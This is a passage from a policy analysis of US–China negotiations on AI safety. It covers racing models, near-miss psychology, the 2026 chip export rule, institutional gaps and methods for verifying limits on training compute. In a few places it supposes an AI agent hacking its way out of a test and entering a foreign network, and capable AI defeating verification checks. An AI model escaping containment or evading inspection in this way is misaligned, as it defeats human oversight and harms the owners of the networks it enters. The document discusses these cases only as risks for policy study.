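An AI agent that breaks into a well-defended military network is alarming, but it also shows generals what such an agent could do for them. Suppose the incident raises both countries' risk estimate, p, to 0.3, raises the payoff for racing alone to 7, and lowers the other state's payoff to −4. Racing is then the better choice against a restrained rival if p is below 0.4, and against a racing rival if p is below 0.6. At 0.3, both states race whatever they expect of each other, because the larger payoff cancels the effect of the greater risk.

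The effect therefore depends on the kind of incident. If people conclude that nobody can control advanced AI, it looks less valuable, since a weapon is worth less when its owner can't control it. A successful attack by people who used AI as they intended makes it look more valuable. Many incidents would have both effects. For example, an agent that hacks its way out of a test shows that its developers can't control it and that it is good at hacking.

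### What the model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that one racer creates half as much risk as two. If one racer were as dangerous as two, a state whose rival was already racing would not reduce the risk by holding back, and would still end up four points worse off. The game would then be an assurance game at any risk above 0.1, and no incident would be bad enough to make either state stop while the other kept racing.

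The model also gives each state one choice, whereas real governments can take small steps and respond to each other over years. It assumes that the two are equally advanced, though the United States is ahead, and that each government controls its AI companies. It leaves out cheating, though a state that promises restraint and secretly races would look the same to its rival as one that keeps its word, at least for a while.

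Robert Jervis put the fear of exploitation at the centre of *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate if mutual cooperation benefits them more or mutual competition harms them more. It also helps if a state gains less by exploiting the other's restraint, loses less when the other exploits it, or has more reason to expect cooperation. A warning shot mainly increases the harm that states expect from racing. It doesn't protect a state that holds back alone, so on Jervis's reasoning it would help to add measures that do, such as better defences.

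Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI for cybersecurity makes them hard to tell apart, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help either to repair them or to exploit them. After a serious cyberattack, Washington might order an emergency programme of AI defence, and Beijing might reasonably see it as preparation for an attack. Both could then speed up their AI development even if neither wanted a conflict.

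*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and the winner takes everything. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

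If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6, and if enmity falls to 0.3, the leader takes every precaution.

The teams in this model understand the danger perfectly and still cut corners, so learning from an incident only that AI is dangerous would make no difference. An incident could help by reducing the hostility between them, but it might as easily increase that hostility if each side blamed the other. Surprisingly, risk in the model also rises as the teams learn more about capabilities, including their own, so an incident that revealed how close a rival was could do harm. This doesn't undermine Sheehan's case for "mutual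 awareness", because he wants governments to learn about each other's safety work, not about who is ahead.

### Near misses can reassure people

Research suggests that people may feel safer after a near miss. The argument so far depends on the opposite, that an incident raises governments' estimates of the risk.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck kept it from failing. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed.

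In another set of experiments, participants had to operate a Mars rover whose wheels might be damaged. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People in that group chose the riskier option more often.

The situation felt less risky to them, but they had not necessarily decided that failure was less probable. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling of risk from the calculated probability of failure. If leaders react the same way, an intelligence agency could keep reporting a risk of 0.3 to a president who behaved as if it were 0.1.

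Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that in a later study by the same researchers and Matthew Cronin, both ordinary people and professional risk experts bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had experienced a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for the reason in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. They found that participants who read about a harmless near miss felt more optimistic than others but were no fonder of risk.

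A near miss can alarm people too. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examine when people become complacent and when they act, using cases such as a storm that threatens an oil rig. In *Close encounters*, Dillon attributes the difference largely to how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that somebody avoided conclude that the system is resilient and take fewer precautions, while those who see a disaster that almost happened feel vulnerable and take more. Signs of the harm the event could have done make people more likely to feel vulnerable.

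AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, a guide for safety professionals, calls it "unequivocal" that near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them. Evidence from other fields is more mixed. Some studies of farmers found that a close call made them more cautious, and others found that it made them less so, according to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on injury risk among Irish agricultural students. Dillon also cites research on people who evacuated in South Carolina in 1996 before Hurricane Bertha missed the state. The false alarm had only a minor effect on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

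These studies tested individuals, who often faced imaginary storms and never had to bargain with a rival. But the two ways of seeing a near miss apply easily to AI. A company that stops an agent just before it does serious damage can say that its safeguards worked or that they almost failed, and it has a commercial reason to say they worked. American officials might accept the company's account while Chinese officials saw a narrow escape, and then only one government would be frightened. Dillon lists it as an open question which interpretation prevails when people who disagree have to decide together.

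### Knowing where the danger begins

Even if both governments were frightened and wanted to avoid disaster, they would still need some idea of where to stop. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this matters in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pot, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing one euro each. Every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost 15 euros. Players could propose targets and make pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

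When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, groups usually reached it. This changed little when the loss could be anywhere from 10 to 20 euros. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

The incentives explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149, one more chip costs a player at most one euro and saves that player 15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, who also gets the 5-cent payment, so the player spends a euro to gain 20 cents. The group as a whole gains two euros. Everyone would therefore be better off if everyone contributed, but each player does better by not contributing.

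In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that players behaved very differently above and below a certain width. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip becomes worth its price once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore halve the uncertainty without removing the incentive to hold back.

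A disaster caused by a fairly weak AI system would teach governments more about how bad the harm could be than about the point at which people would lose control of a stronger system. If governments behaved like the students, they would agree that catastrophe must be avoided and then do too little to prevent it. An incident would help more if investigators could link the danger to something both countries can measure, such as how long a system can work without supervision. Finding that link would require the kind of diagnosis that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers can't yet make.

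Two governments might do better than ten students, because neither can go unnoticed in a large group and they deal with each other repeatedly. But the students knew that there was a threshold and what would happen if they missed it. Both points are still unsettled for AI.

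## Political and institutional obstacles

Even if the United States and China knew exactly where the danger begins, they would still have to want an agreement and have people able to carry it out. Two presidents can decide in an afternoon that they want one, and can reverse that decision just as quickly. Building an agency that can test frontier models and act on the results takes much longer, but a government can do it without its rival's help.

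### The chip dispute

The most active dispute is over computing power. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly cover renting access to them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in foreign data centres, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers.

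On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give companies from China, or from certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a frontier model takes far more. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,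 Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had complained on 12 November that Washington was promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China.

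The way Washington introduced the rule may also have reduced trust in it. Commerce had previously told companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that the 2023 rule banned such rentals all along. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the United States would later reinterpret its assurances about AI as well.

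So far, though, the dispute has not stopped the talks. Xi hosted Trump on 19 November, the day lawyers expected the rule to take effect, and officials kept preparing the November session of the AI dialogue. The clearest damage is to contact between specialists. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutes that can evaluate models, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to the Asia Society briefing, this would make it awkward for the academy to take part in a dialogue.

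Negotiators have coped by keeping chips out of the AI talks. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the agenda in the AI discussions (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). This separation is harder to maintain now that the Treasury is making chip policy. In May Bessent told CNBC that he did not know of any approvals for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, and that such decisions belonged to Commerce, as Lawder reported. By November the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written Commerce's new rule, according to Mint. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, therefore also runs one of the departments behind the restrictions.

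Bessent could in principle offer chips in exchange for safety measures, but the offer might not be worth much. The H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is developing its own.

The United States and China can negotiate a hotline for warnings or an exchange of test methods without also negotiating over chips. They can't do the same for a limit on training frontier models, because it would largely restrict how each country uses its chips.

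### Accusations of copying and hacking

American officials, security agencies and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of systematically distilling American models. Beijing calls the accusations groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies, The Business Times reported. American officials have also cited reports that hackers used Chinese AI tools in cyberattacks, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

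These accusations do the most harm to talks on cybersecurity, which is on nearly every list of shared risks. American officials would have to talk about weaknesses in power grids with a government they accuse of breaking into them in order to discuss how an AI model might attack one. Even a request for information can look like espionage. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Beijing sees American AI companies working closely with their government and concludes that they are becoming part of the national-security state.

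There is no public evidence that the accusations have ended a round of talks, but they may have prevented some contacts from starting. According to Asia Society, by mid-2026 American officials, including the government's own model testers, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. Suspicion is a plausible cause, but the officials may have had no instructions to engage.

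The two countries could avoid this problem by starting with another subject, but that would postpone discussion of cyberattacks, where AI systems have already caused incidents. Asia Society suggests that AI misuse involving nuclear or biological weapons may be the easiest topic for technical exchange, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. The US government also has relevant experience, as the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024.

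### Different meanings of safety

Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Officials then run classified tests, mainly of cyber capabilities, and the benchmark for deciding which models qualify is also secret. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, which supervises online content, is the main body that approves generative AI services for release. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. An American negotiator who calls a model dangerous may therefore mean that it passes a hacking threshold he is not allowed to disclose, while the Chinese agency with the most regulatory experience has worked largely on forbidden content.

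Bessent has made the difference harder to resolve by suggesting that the American definition should prevail, which Beijing is unlikely to accept. In May he said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world", as Lawder reported.

The lack of common definitions may already be hampering the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, Bessent had described the channel as a line for national security incidents, which might exclude a serious accident at a private company.

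But the two governments can agree on which events to warn each other about without agreeing on what safety means. For example, they could promise a warning if an AI agent escapes from a test and enters a foreign network. China could contribute practical experience with incident reporting. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

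### Dependence on two presidents

At the start of their Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has two years left in office. His advisers disagree about how tough to be on China, and Beijing sees him as its best protection against further chip controls, according to an economist quoted in The Straits Times.

That protection may weaken in January, when a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which analyses conflicts, expects Democrats to press the administration for stricter controls on advanced chips. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year but did not think it would change America's basic choice to compete.

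The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is the most fragile result. No text has been published, so a future president could easily deny that the United States ever agreed to it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would operate, so officials have little guidance for carrying it out.

Regular meetings below the presidential level offer some protection. In 1998 the two countries signed an agreement on military safety at sea and in the air, and their officers still meet under it. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that they met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit and settled their agenda for 2027. The arrangement has outlasted several American presidents, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. A similar 20-month break in an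 AI warning line could leave the two countries without it during a crisis, when they would need it most.

### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society briefing argues that both countries would struggle to carry out an agreement even if their leaders wanted one. It calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test frontier AI are usually not the people who can give orders. An effective system would need to combine technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders, but in both countries these are spread across different institutions.

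On the American side, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has the most expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license models or stop their release.

CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable model, it used export-control law, which another part of the Commerce Department administers.

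Several other agencies want a say. The National Security Agency has technical expertise and great influence, but few governments would choose an intelligence service to open talks about trust with a rival. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order, though its remit is cybersecurity, not AI in general. The State Department has an arms control bureau, but the bureau's methods may not suit products that private companies sell.

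The Treasury has gained the most influence since June. Bessent leads the dialogue with China, and the November rule shows that his department can now direct part of Commerce's work. His involvement gives the talks authority, but his small staff has not traditionally worked on AI and would have to rely on expertise from CAISI and others.

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and institutes at Tsinghua University, not a government agency. Several members test models, but the network does not, and it has no power over companies.

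Authority in China is spread at least as widely:

- The Cyberspace Administration controls the registration of generative AI services.
- The industry ministry handles technical standards, and the science ministry handles research.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, oversees investment and computing infrastructure.
- The public security and state security ministries deal with cybercrime and intelligence.
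- The foreign ministry represents China in international talks but can't direct any of the others.
- The armed forces follow AI through a separate chain of command.

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side of the dialogue, is responsible for finance and trade. Other senior leaders supervise technology policy and the internet regulator. He can speak to Bessent with authority on tariffs, but he would need Xi's backing to make promises about testing models or restraining the armed forces. Asia Society attributes this fragmentation partly to Xi, who has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of putting one institution in charge.

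Progress is still possible. RAND's commentary points out that Americans don't need a single official Chinese counterpart, because several Chinese institutions already do similar work. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to give real powers to a smaller group of testers. That could happen, but it is also possible that neither government will reorganise for talks that may not last.

### Why the Geneva channel lapsed

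Asia Society's main evidence is the failure of the talks that began in Geneva in May 2024. Neither the talks nor the State Department post whose acting holder had helped lead them continued after Trump replaced Biden. Asia Society thinks the talks failed mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran them, rather than institutions with the technical knowledge and power to deal with frontier models.

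The timing partly supports this. Biden remained president for eight months after the Geneva talks, but the two sides never held a second round, so a change of government can't fully explain why the talks stopped. Technical agencies with a programme of joint work might have kept going.

But a lack of will explains those eight months equally well. The Chinese delegation had used the first meeting to object to American technology restrictions, and perhaps neither government saw much point in another. Later events also weaken the case that capacity was the main obstacle. In November 2024 Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons without any new agency, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi restarted the AI talks before either country had closed the gap. Leaders can evidently open a channel or declare a principle when they want to. The Geneva meeting is better evidence that a channel with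 no permanent home is fragile than that more technical staff would have saved it.

The gaps in institutions are probably easier to fix than the rivalry between the two governments. If Trump and Xi fully agreed on what they wanted, they could announce a common ban on AI-designed weapons the next day, but someone would still have to set thresholds, test models and judge whether a reported incident was serious. Both countries already have people with many of these skills, so they might fill the gaps in a year or two. Reorganising institutions would not remove the rivalry. Even if each country had an excellent and powerful AI agency, and the two agencies ran a warning line and compared test methods, they would still work for governments that were trying to get ahead of each other.

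### What joint safety work can give away

Fear of leakage is partly a question of will and partly one of capacity, because a government with skilled officials can judge more accurately what is safe to share. The fear has a sound technical basis. RAND describes three ways in which safety research can make models more capable:

- The same technique serves both purposes. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones, to make models refuse dangerous requests. It can equally well train a model to follow Communist Party ideology.
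- Someone repurposes a test. An evaluation that measures how well a model can hack also provides a score to aim for when training it to hack.
- Research has unexpected uses. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of models in order to make them safer, and a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. More efficient designs are particularly useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

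RAND adds that making AI safer might encourage China to use it more boldly. Permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, raised a similar concern. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, but American policymakers worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had the technology.

Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these techniques eventually. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up, so it would start with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting.

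Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of joint work in more detail. For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal other national secrets or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They judged that cooperation would be easier in the first two areas in the table than in the other two.

| Area | Main reason for the judgement | Remaining danger |
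|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | They confirm what a developer has already declared, so they seldom reveal how to improve a model | Inspectors might learn about hardware or security, or a rival might plant a hidden flaw that lets it cheat |
| Shared protocols | They write down what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model | Governments might bend the standards to suit their own companies |
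| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous systems | A partner might tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities can also improve its performance | Joint tests might expose the models or sensitive national information |

The dividing line has exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluations of false or biased content carry little risk, and that general testing software is safer to share than computing power. They based these judgements on reasoning about the technology rather than on measured leaks, and did not estimate how much each area of cooperation would improve safety. Studying verification together also does not ensure that it will work between rivals.

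Their analysis suggests a different order from the one Bessent has described. He hopes to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which falls in the more difficult half of the table. The two governments could work on a common definition of an AI incident with less risk because it would be a protocol, and the warning line can't function without that definition.

Fear of leakage has not stopped American and Chinese scientists from working together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it remained so in the latest complete data that Bucknall and colleagues used. Most American work in the field, though, had no foreign co-author. But universities can publish jointly without revealing state secrets, so their collaboration is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies would allow.

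### Which obstacles matter most

This section ranks the political and institutional obstacles to agreements that would restrict AI development. The ranking is a judgement, and it excludes verification, which might be a bigger obstacle than any listed here.

1. Competition over chips and capability, because any serious limit would directly affect what each government is competing for.
2. Dependence on two presidents, because a limit would have to last much longer than Trump's remaining time in office.
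3. The expertise-authority gap, which both governments could narrow if they chose to.
4. Accusations of copying and hacking, which make cybersecurity hard to discuss but leave other subjects open.
5. Leakage, which negotiators can reduce by choosing safer areas of work.
6. Different meanings of safety, which a list of specific events would largely get round.

Trump and Xi have already agreed to have a warning line, so the first obstacle in that case is the gap between expertise and authority. Each government has to name an office that can recognise a serious incident and has permission to call the other government.

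## Whether each side could check the other's compliance

A hotline for warnings needs officials to answer it, but almost no inspection. If Beijing warned that an AI agent had broken into American networks, American engineers could look for it there. If Beijing said nothing, Washington might not know about the agent for some time, but it would be no worse off than without the agreement.

The more an agreement asks of the two governments, the more each has to check:

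- Exchanging test methods: whether the other side's developers really run the tests they describe, and on the same model that they release.
- Declaring large training runs in advance: whether the list is complete.
- Limiting training: where the chips are and what they are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides checking compliance with a limit into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers describe their declared computing truthfully, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centres.

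### The size of a training run

Compute is easier to check than the other ingredients of AI because it is physical. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations or more, and each chip delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The smallest banned run would take 100,000 chips 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes.

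| Chips | Power | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | about 2 weeks |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | about 145 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | about 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | about 40 years |

A government that wanted to cheat could use fewer chips to attract less attention, but training would take longer, and after four years the model would probably be out of date. This trade-off is the main reason to think a limit on training could be checked at all.

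### Six ways of checking

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it could expose | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracing chips | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before tracing began | The size of a country's computing base | Partial, from public records |
| Satellite and power data | Large cooling plants and steady, heavy electricity use | Small or disguised sites | Few from satellites, more from electricity records | Satellites work now, but a rival's electricity records need its consent |
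| Inspections | Undeclared chips and altered equipment | Sites nobody knows about | Bottlenecks, and military work at the same site | Familiar from arms control, but not in use for AI |
| Records of computing work | Jobs that differ from the declaration | Work on unmonitored chips | Models, code and data, if the protection fails | Small pilots |
| On-chip mechanisms | What each chip ran, in the most detail | Older chips, and flaws planted in new ones | The same, if the chip's security fails | Some features exist, but are not secure enough for this use |
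| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Small, loyal conspiracies | Whatever the person knows | Could start soonest |

New chips are easier to trace than old ones because so few factories can make them. For chips already sold, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the run above needs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

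Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. At about 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also ambiguous, since smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw heavy, steady power too. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

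Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing without stealing the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe one way to do this:

1. A device on the data centre's network turns the passing data into short codes. The codes don't reveal the data, but they would no longer match if anyone altered the data afterwards.
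2. The developer later sends the real data and code to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and test whether the work followed the rules. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

Baker and colleagues add that inspectors can rerun samples of the declared work and use power meters to check whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. Without this check, a developer could report one run honestly and hide another on the same machines.

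The chips could keep such records themselves, and some already have security features that would help. But each government would have to trust that the chip's maker had not hidden anything inside it. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust records from Nvidia's chips, and American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei's.

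Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but it is hard to know how well they would work. Baker and colleagues say this depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal they are. A secret training run that needed thousands of engineers would risk exposure, but one that needed only thirty, working for a security ministry, might stay secret, especially in a country where reporting it to foreigners would mean prison.

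No method has to be perfect if several work independently. Suppose, for illustration, that chip tracing has a 50 percent chance of catching a secret training run, satellites and power data 40 percent, and whistleblowers 30 percent. The chance that the run would go undetected is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent. Real methods may fail together, for example if the chips are inside a closed military base with its own power station.

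### How progress in AI weakens the check

The example assumes that a dangerous model needs one long training run in one place. Better algorithms reduce the computing required. If they cut it by two thirds each year, after two years a developer could get the same result with a ninth of the computing, and 10,000 chips would need about 160 days instead of four years. The treaty's limit would have to fall just as fast, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

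Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Fifteen sites with about 6,700 chips each would draw just over 9 MW per site, too little for satellites to detect reliably. If the sites worked together without losing efficiency, they would finish in the same 145 days, but they would have to exchange a lot of data, which intelligence services might notice. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will work well and design their scheme to handle it, but inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

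Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the attempts that succeed, can be hard to identify because much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which can look like ordinary service to customers. A developer can also start from a finished model and need far fewer operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty therefore sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for this later training, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals. On the assumptions above, 100 chips would reach that ceiling in 29 days, and they would fit in the shipping container. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the defence website War on the Rocks, writes that a model can also gain abilities without any new training if its owner gives it more computing time to reason. He considers training compute a useful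 warning sign for now but not a permanent measure of capability.

A treaty could restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking such restrictions, and gives decentralised training as an example of work that a treaty might ban to protect its verification system. Testing ideas takes compute and few people can advance the frontier, which would help inspectors, but AI systems that do research would reduce the need for those people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI can't defeat.

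### When civilian and military uses look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the main obstacle to checking compliance is the nature of AI. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear energy has both kinds of use, but nuclear work happens in a small number of dedicated facilities, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or car industry.

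Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses look alike. Inspectors then need deep access to tell whether a state is complying, and that access also reveals a lot of other information. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control and place AI in it. Software that plans deliveries for a shop can also plan supplies for an army, and an inspector could tell the difference only by examining code and data that companies and generals want to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI".

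Their argument applies fully to rules on military AI. Two otherwise identical drones can differ in whether their software waits for a person's approval, so an outsider could hardly check the human control that Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen. The argument applies less well to a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know whether a model had a civilian or military purpose. But they would still be working in data centres that might serve both purposes, and Daley points out that they could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

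Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is meant to let a state prove compliance without revealing these secrets. If it worked, inspectors would need much less of the disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe consider unavoidable. Daley says it is conjecture whether any such system would withstand a hostile state. He also expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying shares less data, so its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

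Technical progress alone won't settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Daley notes that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The superpowers later settled for a partial ban.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would make military AI easier to recognise through digital watermarks, separate hardware or special safety features. They see rockets as an encouraging precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. The cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage,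 whereas Bessent's warnings about losing the race imply that the advantage would be large and lasting.

### What inspectors have achieved elsewhere

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They conclude that strong inspection powers are essential. Their clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal means of verification. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. The outside world learned its scale from two scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992.

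Inspectors have also needed help from people with inside knowledge. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA later confirmed the violation. These cases suggest that whistleblowers and intelligence would matter for AI even if the technical methods worked well.

Detecting a violation has often been easier than doing anything about it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can order an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected country can't refuse. Yet Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the OPCW in 2013. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so neither could rely on the Council to punish the other.

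The START treaties are the closest parallel because they involved two rivals. They allowed short-notice inspections, and a joint commission settled disputes about the original treaty. But Russia halted inspections under the latest version, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could halt AI inspections in the same way. An agreement can also end even if one side is complying. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to it.

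Five cases can't show how often inspection succeeds, and Wasil and colleagues did not test their lessons on agreements outside the sample.

### Catching a violation in time

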